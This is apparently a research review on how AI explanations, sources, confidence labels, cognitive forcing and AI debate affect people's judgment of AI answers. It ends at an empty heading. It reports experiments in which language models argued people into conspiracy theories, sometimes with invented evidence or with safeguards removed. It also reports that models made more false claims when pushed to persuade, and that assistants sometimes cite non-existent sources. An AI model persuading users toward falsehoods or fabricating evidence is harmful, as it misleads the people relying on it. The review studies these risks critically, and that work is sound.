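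Other participants could choose whether to see the AI's fact-checks. Those who chose to see them were more likely to believe false headlines, even ones that ChatGPT had correctly labeled false. People may have chosen to see a fact-check because they were already inclined to believe the headline, so the fact-checks didn't necessarily cause the difference.

### Longer explanations and greater confidence

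If explanations make people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones, longer explanations might have a stronger effect. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* by asking 301 people to estimate the chance that an AI's answers to exam and trivia questions were correct.

Discrimination was measured as how often a person rated a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Someone who couldn't tell them apart would score 50%. People who read ordinary AI explanations scored about 59% or 60%. The models' internal probabilities, which participants couldn't see, scored between 75% and 78%. Those probabilities therefore contained usable information about which answers were doubtful that the explanations did not convey.

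In a second set of experiments, answers came with a long explanation (around 100 words), a short one (around 25 to 35 words), or only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and most confident in answers with long ones. But discrimination was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, and the statistical test favored the hypothesis of no real difference.

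Both scores are low partly because the researchers varied how sure the AI sounded without regard to whether its answer was likely to be right. When they looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Readers may therefore learn more about an answer's reliability from a plain "I am not sure" than from another 70 words of reasons. Being told the AI was unsure did not help participants answer the questions correctly themselves, though, because they could know an answer was doubtful without knowing which one was right.

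A much smaller experiment found the same gap when a model explained how it reached its answers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people tried to predict how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Seeing the model's explanations raised their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

### Arguing people into conspiracy theories

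Some of the researchers who used AI conversations to reduce belief in conspiracy theories have since tested whether such conversations can also increase it. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI instructed to argue either for or against it. Nearly all of the theories were false. In three of the experiments, the AI was also allowed to invent evidence.

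The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o from which the research organization FAR.AI had removed the safeguards. The second used the ordinary version, which promoted conspiracy theories just as readily. In the third, the AI was told to use only accurate claims, and the fourth compared newer models. The table gives the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Argued for the theory | Argued against it |
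|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Unless the AI had to be accurate, true claims were not consistently more persuasive than false ones. Gemini was better at arguing against the conspiracy theories, while Claude was somewhat better at arguing for them. During the conversation, one participant went from 49% to 99% confident that the government sprays chemicals from planes to control behavior.

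In the first two experiments, participants also thought that the AI arguing for the theory gave stronger arguments and more new information, though the AI arguing against it got better ratings when the researchers pooled all four experiments. Very large changes were more common when the AI argued for the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard arguments against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it.

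Much of the misleading material was true. When ordinary GPT-4o argued for a theory, fewer than a quarter of its checkable claims were false. Belief rose by 11.5 points even in the quarter of those conversations whose claims were most accurate. The AI could pick suggestive facts and leave out the context showing that they didn't support the theory. A reader who checked each fact might find no errors and still end up with a false belief.

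The instruction to be accurate nevertheless cut the rise in belief by more than half, while arguments against the theories worked about as well as before. In 15% of the conversations in which the AI was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and often argued against the theory instead. Belief fell by 14 points in those conversations. Even when the AI did promote the theory, its arguments were only 64% as effective as in the second experiment. Costello and colleagues treat this third experiment as exploratory because they didn't preregister it separately.

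OpenAI's GPT-5.2 behaved similarly without any instruction to be accurate. It argued for the theory in only about a fifth of the conversations where it was supposed to, and belief fell by 14 points on average. The protection therefore came from the model, and these experiments provide no evidence that participants got better at spotting bad arguments.

The damage was also reversible. In the first experiment, a second conversation that corrected the AI's false claims lowered belief by 19 points, leaving it about 6 points below where it started. But these participants had just read that the AI had probably misled them, and the second AI had a full transcript of what the first one had said. Someone who picks up a false belief from an ordinary assistant is unlikely to get such a thorough correction.

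In the fourth experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. After hearing arguments against the theory, the proportion willing to share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. Arguments for the theory raised that proportion by only about 9 points with Claude and Grok, narrowly missing statistical significance, and had no detectable effect with Gemini. People seem to be more careful about what they say in public than about what they come to believe, which is reassuring for social media but doesn't help someone who takes a medicine after asking an AI about it.

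### More facts and more errors

Asking AI systems to give more evidence may make them more persuasive, whether or not they are right. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, most of which had instructions to change their minds. The researchers tried eight styles of persuasion, including storytelling and appeals to people's moral values. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best. It shifted opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as possible.

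Models were more persuasive when they made more checkable claims, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim. But the extra claims were less reliable. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but the share of its claims that were accurate was about 12.5 points lower.

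Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a conversation with the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions contained about 22 checkable claims, of which 30% were inaccurate. The averages across all conditions were 5.6 claims and 16%. People in the most persuasive conversations therefore heard between six and seven inaccurate claims instead of about one, and roughly three times as many accurate claims.

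The falsehoods don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Among the newer models that Costello and colleagues tested, 89% of Gemini's claims in favor of conspiracy theories were false, compared with 41% of Claude's, yet Claude raised belief more. The most likely explanation is that a model pressed to make more factual claims runs short of accurate ones and adds false ones, which readers also find convincing.

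Since the issues were matters of opinion, we can't tell from this research whether people moved toward the truth. Methods that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate, which is a worry if companies train assistants to give answers that users find convincing. This trade-off isn't inevitable, since training a set of open models on transcripts of successful conversations made their claims more accurate and left their persuasiveness about the same.

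### Why empty reasons can work

The classic evidence that people respond to the mere presence of a reason comes from three field experiments reported in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). In the best known, someone asked to go ahead of a person about to use a photocopier, sometimes adding "because I have to make copies". That reason is empty, since everybody at a photocopier has to make copies, but when the favor was small, it worked about as well as a real one.

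Langer and colleagues thought that people recognize the familiar form of a request followed by a reason and comply without taking in the meaning. But when the favor was bigger, a reason with no information in it worked no better than none. Valerie Folkes partly replicated the research in 1985 and found that people were less willing to help when the reason was something the asker could control, which suggests that they were paying attention to the reason.

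In 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues tested empty explanations in a software prototype that gave nutrition advice. Users trusted it about as much with empty explanations as with real ones. But the experiment had only 30 participants, and it measured how much they said they trusted the advice, not whether they followed bad advice.

It is often sensible to treat reasons as a sign of knowledge, because a person who can explain an answer usually knows more about the subject than one who can't, and making up a detailed explanation takes work. A language model can easily produce a detailed explanation for any answer, so its explanations are a much weaker sign that the answer is right.

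Even so, people evidently do notice whether an AI explanation contains evidence and whether the evidence fits the conclusion, so the photocopier study is a poor model of how they read these explanations. An AI that argued against conspiracy theories lost most of its effect when it used no facts or reasoning. Hackenburg and colleagues found that more facts persuaded people more, and Danry and colleagues found that illogical explanations persuaded them less. But people mostly can't tell just from reading whether the evidence is true or what the AI has left out. The skeptics are therefore right that explanations persuaded readers whether or not they were correct in many of these experiments, but inattention is probably not the main reason.

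### When it pays to defer

Supporters of AI explanations can accept most of this view and still want explanations, because readers who follow a good AI more often usually become more accurate, even if they can't tell when it is wrong. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, explanations raised accuracy from 59% to 74%. Reading the Wikipedia passages raised accuracy about as much but took two and a half minutes per claim instead of one.

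Readers can also become less accurate by overruling an AI. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants went along with the AI's answer to exam questions 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions.

This argument supports deferring to a good AI, but it doesn't show that the AI has to give reasons. People might defer just as much to a bare answer if they knew how often the AI was right. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, people were not detectably more accurate with explained predictions than with bare ones. Whoever controls the AI can also mislead people who defer to it, as the conspiracy experiments showed.

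But the better the AI gets, the harder it is to object to deference on grounds of accuracy. Suppose people respond to right and wrong explanations as they did in the experiment by Si and colleagues, but the AI is right 95% of the time instead of 78%. They would judge about 84% of claims correctly with its explanations and about 78% with the Wikipedia passages. If they believed everything the AI said, they would get 95% right.

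## Whether readers can and do check what the AI gives them

A reader who can quickly check an AI's answer doesn't have to either defer to it or work everything out alone. Some researchers therefore think that an explanation makes readers more accurate if checking it takes less effort than solving the problem, and if readers do check. That would explain why explanations gave so little help to people predicting whether students had passed a course, who had no way to check the predictions.

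### Explanations that work like proofs

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) makes this argument with a maze. Suppose an AI says there is a way through. Without more information, a person has to take its word or solve the maze. If the AI also draws its path, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Many problems in computer science are similar, in that finding a solution can take a very long time but checking one is quick.

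The benefit could be large. Suppose the AI is right on a fraction *a* of questions and a person working alone is right on a fraction *h*. If the person can always tell whether the AI's answer is right, they can accept its right answers and solve the other questions themselves. Their accuracy is then *a* + (1 − *a*) × *h*. With an AI that is right 60% of the time and a person who is right half of the time, that comes to 80%, which is better than either manages alone. In Fok and Weld's own example, even an AI that is right only 10% of the time raises a person's accuracy from 80% to 82%. (The formula assumes that people do as well on the questions the AI gets wrong as on the rest, which is optimistic if the same questions are hard for both.)

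Most explanations don't let readers check an AI's answer without doing the task themselves. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that wrongly classifies a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The reviewer goes on to call the film terrible, but to discover this, the reader has to read the whole review, which was the original task. By contrast, if an AI gives Ulm as Einstein's birthplace and highlights a sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that says so, the reader can confirm the answer from that sentence alone.

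A small change to the question can also make an explanation of little use. Suppose the maze has three exits and the person wants to know which is nearest. A path to one exit shows that it can be reached, but not that the others are farther away. Fok and Weld predict that drawing this one path wouldn't help people much, while drawing the shortest path to every exit would. Similarly, an assistant that recommends one of three products and gives reasons only for its choice doesn't show the reader that the other two are worse.

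Readers can't always treat a bad explanation as a sign of a wrong answer. An AI may give a plausible reason for a wrong answer. It may also give a poor reason for a right one, which may lead a careful reader to reject the right answer. A reader who does catch a mistake still has to find the right answer without help. For some questions, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend, nobody can check the answer when the decision has to be made.

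Fok and Weld support their argument with 29 results from earlier research. In five cases, they judged that the explanations let people check the AI's answers, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. They judged that the explanations in the other 24 cases didn't allow this. People working with the AI beat both in only three of those 24, and in those three they also did so when they saw just the AI's answer and its confidence.

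The pattern may look neater than it is, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations were checkable after the results were known, and some could have been classified either way. For example, they classed written explanations of logic questions as uncheckable, although a reader can compare the explanation with the wording of the question. A more convincing test would vary how easy the same answers are to check and measure what people do.

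### Changing the cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested this in five experiments with 731 people in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They think people follow wrong answers partly because they weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task. For instance, an AI might explain its estimate of the calories in a meal by listing the calories in each ingredient, but someone who can't judge the meal probably can't judge the ingredients either.

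Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze that measured 10, 25 or 50 squares on each side. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

In the smallest mazes, seeing the path made no difference to overreliance. The researchers had expected this, because people could easily solve those mazes themselves. They had expected a benefit in the medium mazes but didn't find one. Seeing the path helped only in the largest mazes, where it saved people a lot of work. People who saw it there followed wrong suggestions less often and chose the right exit more often.

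The researchers then made the explanation harder to use by replacing the highlighted path with written directions, such as "left, up, right". The directions contain the same information as the path, but following them through a large maze is tedious. People who got them followed wrong suggestions about as often as people who got no explanation. Another version made mistakes obvious by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall. Overreliance fell to zero with this version, although only 15 people saw it.

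People also followed fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent. This suggests that readers will check AI answers more when they have more to lose from a mistake, and that paid participants with little at stake may seem more gullible than they are.

These experiments are good evidence that the effort of checking matters, because the researchers varied it while keeping the task the same. But their AI's mistakes were unusual because everything a person needed to notice them was on the screen. Every wrong suggestion came with a path that visibly crossed a wall. A language model can explain a wrong answer with an invented fact that looks just like a real one, and the reader then has to look elsewhere to discover that it is false.

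### Logic questions and visual puzzles

The experiments by Cohen and colleagues are closer to how people use language models. In one, 80 people each answered ten questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The researchers chose six questions that ChatGPT-5 got right and four that it got wrong. Everyone saw ChatGPT-5's answer, and some people also saw its explanation, a human expert's explanation, or the probability ChatGPT-5 gave for each option.

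Another 100 people worked on ten visual puzzles, choosing the missing panel of a pattern from eight options. Twenty had no AI help, and the other 80 had help from an AI that was again right on six of the ten. The table shows some results from both experiments.

| Task and what people saw | Followed right answers | Error recovery | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic: ChatGPT's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
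| Logic: answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Logic: answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Logic: answer and ChatGPT's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Visual: answer and probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Visual: answer and the AI's written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |

On the logic questions, ChatGPT's explanations raised people's accuracy by a highly significant 24 points over its answers alone. People who saw the explanations also did better than ChatGPT, which was right 60% of the time. About 16 of the 24 points came from following right answers more often and 8 from correcting wrong ones. People did better in both cases, as supporters of AI explanations predict, so these explanations would help readers however often the AI was right.

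The improvement in error recovery is less certain than the improvement in accuracy, because the paper reports the same test statistic for both, which is probably a mistake. With 20 people in each group and four wrong answers per person, the reported percentages mean that people corrected 38 of 80 wrong answers with ChatGPT's explanations and 22 of 80 without them. That is a sizeable difference for a small experiment, but even with the explanations, people failed to correct more than half of the wrong answers.

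On the visual puzzles, by contrast, people without AI help solved 24.6%, while those who saw the AI's answer solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. Also seeing a written explanation, a heat map of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI, or probabilities made no significant difference. Error recovery was lowest with written explanations, but the differences between the groups narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055).

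A smaller experiment with 27 people separated the effect of the AI's answer from that of its explanation. People solved each visual puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw either a written explanation or a heat map, and could change their answer each time. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% but hardly changed their confidence. Seeing the explanation then raised their confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale but did not improve their accuracy, which was 48.8%.

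The effort needed to check an explanation could explain the difference between the two tasks. A logic question and its explanation are both in words, so a reader can compare them directly. To check a written explanation of a visual pattern, the reader has to turn the words into shapes, much as people in the maze experiments had to trace written directions.

There are other possible reasons. ChatGPT-5 wrote the explanations for the logic questions, while an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote those for the visual puzzles. The researchers also had ChatGPT write a sentence or two about each of the four options instead of defending only its own choice, which could have helped people notice that another option was better. The expert's explanations of the logic questions led to much lower accuracy than ChatGPT's, so it evidently isn't enough that a question can be checked in principle.

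The paper now titled *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration* reached different conclusions in different versions. An earlier version described a "persuasion paradox", in which explanations make people more confident and more reliant on the AI without improving their decisions. It treated the logic results as only a partial exception, because people still missed most of the AI's errors. The latest version drops the paradox, reports that the kinds of help didn't differ significantly on the visual puzzles, and concludes that the best kind depends on the task. The later conclusion fits the results better, since a general paradox is hard to reconcile with a gain of 24 points.

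### When checking makes people less accurate

Readers who benefit from explanations may still do worse than if they had accepted every answer. With ChatGPT's explanations, people rejected about 11% of its right answers to the logic questions. They still got more questions right than ChatGPT did, because four in ten of its answers were wrong. If people behaved the same way with a better AI, they would do worse than the AI once it was right more than about 81% of the time. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, they would get about 87% of questions right with explanations and 61% with answers alone. People would probably reject fewer answers if they learned how good the AI was, but they might also check less.

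Cohen and colleagues calculated how many visual puzzles would have been answered correctly if a computer had chosen between the AI's answer and the person's. The computer would use the AI's answer if the AI rated it at least 10 percentage points more probable than the next option, and the person's answer otherwise. This would have given 69.5% correct answers, more than any group achieved. According to the earlier version of the paper, the researchers didn't try this on the logic questions because ChatGPT usually gave its chosen answer a very high probability, whether or not it was right.

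Fok and Weld argue that following an AI's wrong answer isn't always a mistake. It depends on whether the person had good reason to expect the AI to do better than they would themselves. Similarly, a patient who sees the best doctor in the world and has a bad outcome didn't choose badly. If someone is right 60% of the time and the AI is right 99.999% of the time, following the AI is sensible even when it turns out to be wrong.

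This is a fair point about how to judge readers, but overreliance is still worth measuring, because a wrong answer can do just as much harm to someone who had good reason to believe it. When the stakes are high, a check that takes a few seconds may be worth doing even with a very reliable AI.

### How often people open the sources

People can't check most factual answers by reading the explanation more carefully. Someone who asks about the dose of a drug needs a reliable source to check the answer. AI assistants often provide links to sources, but these help only if people open them.

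Most chatbot users say they check the answers at least sometimes. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 Americans who used AI chatbots at least once a month. Only 39 said they never checked the answers, and 14 said they always did. The most common methods were searching online, looking at the sources the AI provided, and seeing what other people had written about the subject.

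Studies that record what readers do often find that few of them check. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), people answered questions with help from a language model whose answers sometimes came with links. They clicked on at least one link only 22% to 28% of the time. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, only about 7% clicked, even though the questions were about health, which should give people more reason to check.

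Even so, Kim and colleagues found that links to sources made people follow right answers more often and wrong answers less often, whereas explanations made people follow both more often. People who checked the sources were also better at judging when to rely on the AI, though they still followed some wrong answers. Those who chose to click may have been more careful to begin with, so checking may not explain all of their advantage.

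People look at evidence much more often when doing so takes little effort. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people each assessed eight claims with help from an AI that was right on half of them. For each claim, they could open the two documents the AI had used on the same screen. About 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none.

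All participants could see the evidence and had to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. One group got reasons for the verdict, and another got reasons for how certain or uncertain the AI was. A third group got no explanation, just the verdict and the AI's certainty as a percentage.

| What people saw | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
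| Verdict and certainty only | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Reasons for the AI's certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

People in all three groups used correct verdicts about twice as often as wrong ones. The explanations didn't significantly change that ratio, so they neither helped people tell correct verdicts from wrong ones nor made them easier to fool. But the explanations led people to open fewer documents. Many participants apparently treated the explanation as a summary of the evidence, which may be a reasonable way to save time if the summary is accurate.

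The experiment in *Show me the evidence* can't establish that the evidence protected people from being misled, because every group had access to it. In Si and colleagues' experiment, when ChatGPT was wrong, people who saw both its explanation and the Wikipedia passages did worse than people who saw only the passages. The explanations in *Show me the evidence* may have done less harm because they quoted particular parts of the documents, which made it easier to notice when the AI had misread them. It may also have helped that participants could choose to do more research instead of committing to an answer.

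In trial sessions before the main experiment, people judged whether each claim was true, with no time limit. They often read the documents and ignored the AI. To make them pay attention to it, the researchers instead asked whether they would use the AI's verdict, and limited them to five minutes per claim. People who have good evidence and enough time to read it may not need an AI's explanation.

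People who said they trusted the AI more used the evidence less (a correlation of −0.29). This is a problem for any safeguard that depends on readers choosing to check, because the people most likely to accept a wrong answer may be the least likely to look at the evidence. Some participants also gave more credit to documents that contained statistics, even though the researchers had removed the names of the sources, so nobody could tell where the numbers came from.

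### Sources and confidence labels that people don't check

Even if most people don't open links, seeing one could still affect them. Warren, Eser and their team tested this as part of an experiment on 5,151 Americans who used AI at least monthly. Each person saw a picture of a chatbot's answer about caring for a snake plant, solving a physics problem or taking a drug for high blood pressure. Some of the answers were wrong, such as one that said to water the plant every day. The pictures included source icons, a confidence label, both or neither.

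Participants couldn't open the sources, which were only icons in a picture. Before learning whether the answer was right, people who saw source icons trusted the chatbot slightly more than people who saw a confidence percentage, but not significantly more than people who saw nothing extra. With such a large sample, this suggests that source icons alone don't raise trust much. But in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, sources did make people more confident in their own answers. Working links may reassure people more than icons in a picture, even if they don't click them.

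The confidence labels had a small effect on how accurate people thought the answers were, about the same as the effect of whether the answers were right. The researchers had assigned the labels without regard to whether the answers were right. On a scale from 1 to 5, people gave answers with a high-confidence label an average accuracy rating of 3.77, compared with 3.62 for those with a low-confidence label. The average ratings for right and wrong answers were also 3.77 and 3.62, respectively.

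The effects of the different indicators disappeared when the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, as one would expect, since people no longer needed clues to judge it. Misleading labels can still do harm, because people who use a chatbot often act on an answer before finding out that it was wrong, if they ever do. The researchers measured people's impressions of the chatbot, not whether they followed its advice.

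People don't agree on what an AI's confidence means, either. The researchers interviewed eight AI users and found that some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to be the proportion of the answer that was accurate or that came from the source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked its answer, so users didn't need to check it again. A label meant to tell people when to be careful could make someone who reads it this way less careful.

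Opening a link helps only if the page exists and supports the answer. AI assistants sometimes misrepresent the pages they cite or invent sources, and one interviewee described following links to websites that didn't exist. Kim and colleagues made sure that their linked pages were of good quality and contained correct information, so their results don't show how readers would fare with an ordinary assistant's citations.

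A requirement to cite sources would do little if nobody checked the citations. Readers who open a quarter of the links at random will, on average, miss three quarters of the bad ones. Someone would have to test regularly how often an assistant's citations support its claims, which experiments on readers can't measure.

### Getting people to check

An assistant could also ask people to check. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar on 477 people who thought they were testing a new AI health assistant. The assistant gave everyone false information, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People found this information more credible when the assistant was more conversational.

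The researchers also varied how people could verify the answer. One group saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Two groups had a button for checking whether evidence supported the answer, which one group could ignore and the other had to press before continuing. A fourth group had no way to check. When the button was optional, nearly half of the participants used it. Only people who pressed the button came to trust the AI less.

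This rate is much higher than the rates for clicking on links, perhaps because one button is easier to use than a list of websites. But people who pressed the optional button may already have had doubts, which could partly explain their lower trust. Because all of the answers were false, the experiment also can't show whether the tool helps people recognize errors or makes them distrust everything. A real verification tool would also sometimes make mistakes.

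Readers can catch some errors without any tool, because an answer may contradict itself. Kim and colleagues found that such inconsistencies reduced overreliance, as Si and colleagues had found with ChatGPT's fact-checks. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether a short lesson would make people more alert to inconsistencies in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. Some of the 604 participants watched a video of less than five minutes that presented language models as machines and explained how they produce text. These participants then relied less on logically inconsistent answers.

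A lesson like this takes little effort and doesn't require anyone to open a source, but it can only help readers catch wrong answers that contain a visible flaw. When a wrong answer is internally consistent, even an alert reader needs outside evidence to spot the error.

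## Making the reader reason, or making two AIs argue

Fazio's participants had to think of an explanation themselves, while people in most experiments on AI advice only read one. The closest AI equivalent of Fazio's request is an assistant that makes users think before they accept an answer. Another proposal leaves the reasoning to AI but has two models argue for opposite answers, in the hope that each will expose the other's mistakes.

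### Thinking before seeing the answer

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suggested that people seldom weigh an AI's explanations one by one. Instead they form a general impression of how good the AI is, and the mere presence of explanations can improve that impression. Doctors use checklists and deliberate pauses to interrupt hasty diagnoses, and Buçinca and colleagues adapted the idea to AI advice in three ways:

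- People answered without help, then saw the AI's suggestion and explanation and could change their answer.
- People saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and its suggestion and explanation appeared after 30 seconds.
- People saw the suggestion and explanation only if they clicked a button to ask for them.

The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals. For each one, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, then choose a replacement that tasted similar but contained less. A simulated AI was right about 75% of the meals. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognize the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing a different ingredient. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognized, so participants could notice what was missing by comparing that list with the picture.

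The table shows how often people found the right ingredient. The middle column combines people who saw the explanation immediately with people who also saw how confident the AI was.

| | No AI | Explanation shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled error recovery and reduced overreliance from 64% to 48%. But people still caught far fewer mistakes than they would have avoided by working alone, and they did no better overall than people who saw explanations immediately. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time with immediate explanations and about 67% with forcing, a loss that roughly offset the gain when the AI was wrong. On these rough figures, forcing would lower overall accuracy if the AI were right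 more than about 80% of the time.

The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment can't show whether people need to commit to an answer or just need a little time.

People rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate explanations (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale). They were also slightly less keen to use the forcing designs often and trusted the AI slightly less, but neither difference was significant. Buçinca and colleagues still describe a trade-off between protecting people from the AI's mistakes and giving them a design they like, because people who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong.

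They also conclude that forcing mainly helps people who enjoy mental effort, but this depends on the measure. On the meals the AI got wrong, forcing raised the rate of finding the right ingredient from 8% to 29% among people who enjoy mental effort and from 9% to 26% among the others. A clear gap appeared only when people also had to choose the best replacement. People who enjoy mental effort then improved from 2% to 11%, while the others did not improve significantly.

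### Questions instead of answers

An assistant can also make people think by asking them questions. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), a four-week study, found that people were better at spotting fake news on their own if the AI tended to ask them guiding questions (a correlation of 0.46) and worse if it tended to give away the answer at the start (−0.31). The paper suggests that questions may teach people to judge news for themselves. But the same correlations would appear if the AI asked more questions of people who were already doing well and gave answers to people who were struggling.

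Participants in *It Matters How You Say It* (2026) especially disliked AI styles that asked them questions. They also took 18.3 seconds longer to evaluate claims with an AI that used Socratic questioning than with the baseline style.

An assistant might get some of the same benefit without asking anything. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) describes an AI that explains why its answer differs from the one a person would probably have given. People who saw these explanations improved their skills more than people who saw ordinary ones, and their decisions were no less accurate. The result is encouraging because these explanations show readers their likely mistake, which an ordinary explanation may never mention.

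In the nearest match to Fazio's experiment, people would write down why they accept or reject an AI's answer. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) came fairly close in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarizing a news article, each with a plan and a draft by GPT-4o. Three of the plans contained a planted error that carried over into the draft. Before giving their final verdict, some participants had to say what the AI had assumed at one step of its plan, by choosing from a list or writing their own answer. Others had to pick the most important step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both questions, and a control group just pressed a button to proceed.

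People who looked for assumptions missed fewer planted errors than people who imagined a step failing. Neither group differed significantly from the control group, so the main finding, that the question about assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance", is weaker than it sounds. But participants thought imagining a failure was more helpful.

A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict the main result. In this analysis, the odds of accurate feedback after the question about assumptions were less than half those in the control group. But people also did better on the tasks with planted errors, whereas in the raw results they did worse. The researchers may have coded the outcome backwards, in which case the question did help. Until they clarify this, the experiment is poor evidence either way.

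### How a debate works

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more knowledgeable than they are. Two models are given opposite answers and defend them over a few rounds, each responding to the other's arguments. A person then judges which answer is right. The proposal assumes that telling a convincing lie is harder than refuting one. If that is true, the model defending the right answer should usually win, even when the judge could not have found the answer alone.

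Researchers often compare debate with a single AI adviser, which argues for one answer while the judge asks it questions. They assign the adviser the wrong answer about half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in a similar position to this judge. The similarity is partial, because people wouldn't keep using an ordinary assistant that was wrong half the time.

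### Debates about stories

In two early experiments, hired writers took the place of the AI models. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, had 194 people answer questions about long passages, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Each question had two possible answers, and people had only 90 seconds with each passage. One group saw only the passage, a second also saw short excerpts that the writers had chosen to support each answer, and a third saw the passage, the excerpts and the writers' arguments.

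People did best with the story and excerpts but no arguments, and worst with the story alone. The excerpts helped even though they were chosen partly to support a wrong answer, but adding the arguments didn't help. A quarter of those who answered a later survey said they mistrusted the arguments.

The writers in that experiment had not responded to each other, so nobody had pointed out the flaws in the wrong argument. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added a round of rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. Sixteen judges, selected for their accuracy in a trial, had up to five minutes for each judgment. They answered 74.8% of questions correctly with the story and excerpts, and 72.2% when they also had the arguments and rebuttals. The difference was not significant and gives no hint that the debate helped.

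*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports a very different result with similar stories. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo read the story and debated for three rounds. The judges saw only their arguments and quotations, not the story, but a computer checked each quotation against the text and marked it as verified or unverified. Judges got 88% of answers right after a debate and 78% after hearing a single adviser. Judges who had only the question and the two possible answers scored 60%, though on a different set of questions.

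The 88% is impressive because people who could read the whole story scored about 89% on questions of this kind. The results probably differ in large part because Parrish's judges could look in the story themselves, while Khan's depended on the debaters for everything they knew about it. When Khan and colleagues tried debates between AI models in which the judge had the same information as the debaters, the judge was usually less accurate with debate than when answering directly.

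Some human judges could question the debaters after each round, while others only read a transcript. Both groups were equally accurate.

### Debates about disputed facts

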